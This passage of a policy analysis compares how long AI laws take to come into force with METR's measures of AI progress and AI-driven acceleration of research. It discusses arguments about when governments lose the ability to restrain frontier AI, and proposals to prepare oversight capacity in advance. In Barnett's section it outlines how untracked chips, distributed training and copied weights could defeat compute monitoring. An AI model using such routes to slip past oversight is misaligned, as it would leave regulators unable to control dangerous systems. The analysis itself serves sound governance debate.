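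| Measure | Start | When officials can enforce it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Executive Order 14409 | Order signed, June 2026 | Never; a voluntary framework followed in August 2026 | 2 months to the framework |
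| SAFE AI Act draft | The day it becomes law, if it does | 18 months later for most measures | At least 18 months |

The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point. The EU's lag was 44 months measured from ChatGPT's release. SB 53 looks quick partly because its sponsor had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Its lag is 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 3, 2027, the first day of its new term, and the president signed it that day, most of its duties would start in July 2028.

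The White House has been much faster, but its testing framework is voluntary and its export order applied only to Anthropic. No legislature has yet produced a binding rule for all frontier developers in less than a year.

Some of the delay is useful. Agencies need time to hire people and write tests, and companies need time to comply, as the EU found with its rules for high-risk uses.

### Comparing the lag with the pace of AI

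The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. An agent usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

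METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The shorter figure probably describes recent years better.

If a measure doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months, the measure grows during the lag by a factor of:

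2^(L/d)

For an 18-month lag and a four-month doubling time, this is 2^4.5, or about 23. The table does the same for other lags.

| Lag | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 22 months | 45-fold | 8.8-fold |

METR's older set of tasks could reliably measure time horizons of up to 16 hours. If a model had a 16-hour horizon and horizons kept doubling every four months, the best model 18 months later would have a horizon of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A rule that lawmakers designed for the first model and that took effect 18 months later would apply to the second.

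The result is sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But an error of up to 10% either way in a four-month doubling time would put growth over 18 months between 17-fold and 32-fold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

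A 23-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 23 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, unlike most work, and they measure little of a model's ability in biology or persuasion. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also be harder at longer lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

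AI's performance on real work also seems to lag behind its benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. In METR's November update, models also did poorly on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

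Danger can also rise in steps. An attack on a power company might take an expert 80 hours. If the trend holds and applies to this kind of work, a horizon that starts at 16 hours will reach 80 hours in a little over nine months, halfway through the 18-month lag. Growth over the rest of the lag would then matter much less for this attack than whether the company had fixed its software. The 23-fold figure is a good reason to doubt that a rule will still fit the models it covers, but no one can use it to predict when those models will become dangerous.

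Officials may have less reliable measurements by the time they need them. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is doubtful if AI systems help to build their successors. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up development in this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as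 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

At twice the old pace, an 18-month delay lets through as much progress as three years used to bring. (Applying this to the 23-fold figure as well could count the same acceleration twice, because a four-month doubling time may already reflect some of it.)

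Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public evidence is mainly a benchmark index, which gives a speed-up of 1.9, or 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Epoch AI also found signs of acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

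Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's finding largely on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.

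Before a government can start writing a rule, somebody has to notice the problem, and that takes time too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. On November 10, almost four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on models it expected to build. If a company with all the data can take that long, a government that relies on published reports will probably take longer.

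Some forecasters think the most important milestone will arrive before any new federal rule could. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, even the forecaster in the group who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast moved this far after one report, so it could move back. If it is right, though, the SAFE AI Act's main duties would begin at least six months too late.

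### How governments could lose the option of restraint

A late rule is still useful if it can undo the damage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may reach a point where they want to restrain AI development and can't. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development, and he has in mind a demanding form of restraint in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move most AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and let rival countries verify all of this.

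Barnett lists 15 ways to lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts models that could substantially help to develop others as dangerous too. Three trends are central to his argument, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Inspectors can't monitor chips they can't find. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smugglers leave no records. The spread of chips is well documented, but nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a few hundred hidden ones would matter little at first. They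 would matter far more if somebody stole a dangerous model, because running one takes only a few chips.

With distributed training, developers could split one large training run across many clusters, each too small for inspectors to monitor. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for this, but Barnett doesn't give an example of anyone secretly training a frontier model this way. Governments could respond by, for example, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for unusual internet traffic.

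Governments can restrict AI research today partly because few people can advance the frontier. If AI systems could do this research, restricting people would achieve much less. Deleting such a system wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copies remain. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. METR's assessment supports the claim that the automation of AI research has started, but not that it has gone far enough to make restrictions on people much less effective.

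Better algorithms make all three trends worse by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If such a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in less than 14 months at the fast rate. A government planning a compute threshold would need to know which rate is closer to the truth.

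Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. This uncertainty supports his argument but also weakens it, because a warning with no testable threshold could justify urgent action in any year. His analysis is also less relevant to audits or liability, which don't depend on finding every chip. But it shows a serious problem with waiting for a milestone such as the automation of AI research, which might convince governments to act but is also one of the developments that would make restraint hardest.

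He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring companies to report on capabilities and incidents. He describes the costs as relatively small. That is a fair description of the reporting requirements, but he also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead.

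### Preparing now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a way to shorten the lag without deciding yet what the rules should be. Their argument for "radical optionality" has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
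3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on preparing to impose them. Companies would report confidentially to a federal agency and publish information that is less sensitive. Employees who warned the government about serious dangers would have legal protection even if no one had broken a law. Congress would give CAISI a statutory basis and more money, and agencies could call on a reserve of outside experts in an emergency. The government would set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft.

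The powers they recommend are flexible. A statute could let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, which would have avoided the problem with SB 1047's fixed threshold. It could also contain an "if-then" rule, passed in advance, that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Most of the political delay would then come before the emergency, but somebody would still have to verify that the condition had occurred. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that verifying this would be difficult without a legal right to see and use the evidence.

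If CAISI already had the staff, tests and secure facilities that the SAFE AI Act requires, Congress might be able to cut the 18-month delay to six months. At a four-month doubling time, the measure would then grow about threefold before the duties began, instead of 23-fold. The White House's use of CAISI's existing testers in 2026 offers some support for the idea that preparation could shorten the delay.

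Winter and Bullock are less convincing about the resources regulation requires. They describe Biden's proposed reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months, which is much less work than the Commerce Department expected. They also argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money and political capital, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify it. Congress can find the money for a larger CAISI fairly easily, but its floor time is limited, and time spent on a whistleblower bill can't go to a bill on binding safety standards.

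### Powers that governments might abuse or never use

People who distrust government worry that an agency built to regulate AI will look for reasons to regulate. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously and deliberately don't recommend broader emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers, but acknowledge that a government would want the same powers in a real emergency.

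They propose building capacities that are hard to misuse, such as testing models well. But testing alone cannot stop a dangerous release. A government with excellent information but no suitable legal power would probably stretch an old law, as the Commerce Department did in June, two months after their essay appeared. A narrow emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act might therefore be safer than none. It would still depend on officials who followed the procedure and courts that could act quickly.

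Flexible definitions raise a related objection. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend a law to more companies without a new vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to allow that. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress can limit what it delegates and supervise the agency. Such limits would make the definition less flexible, so legislators would have to choose how much speed to give up.

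People who want early, strict rules have the opposite worry, that preparation will replace action. Winter and Bullock argue that their proposals deserve support even from people who want a moratorium, because they are more likely to pass. But politicians can point to a new institute or reporting requirement as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Britain, for example, has an excellent testing institute but still no frontier AI bill.

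Barnett also wants to preserve governments' options, but he disagrees with Winter and Bullock about how to do it. They think a government that holds off on strict rules can impose them later, whereas Barnett thinks it may lose that choice if it allows anyone to train a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime. Waiting for better information is sensible if governments could still contain such a model after learning what it can do. If they couldn't, they would need the power to stop a training run before anyone had tested the finished model.
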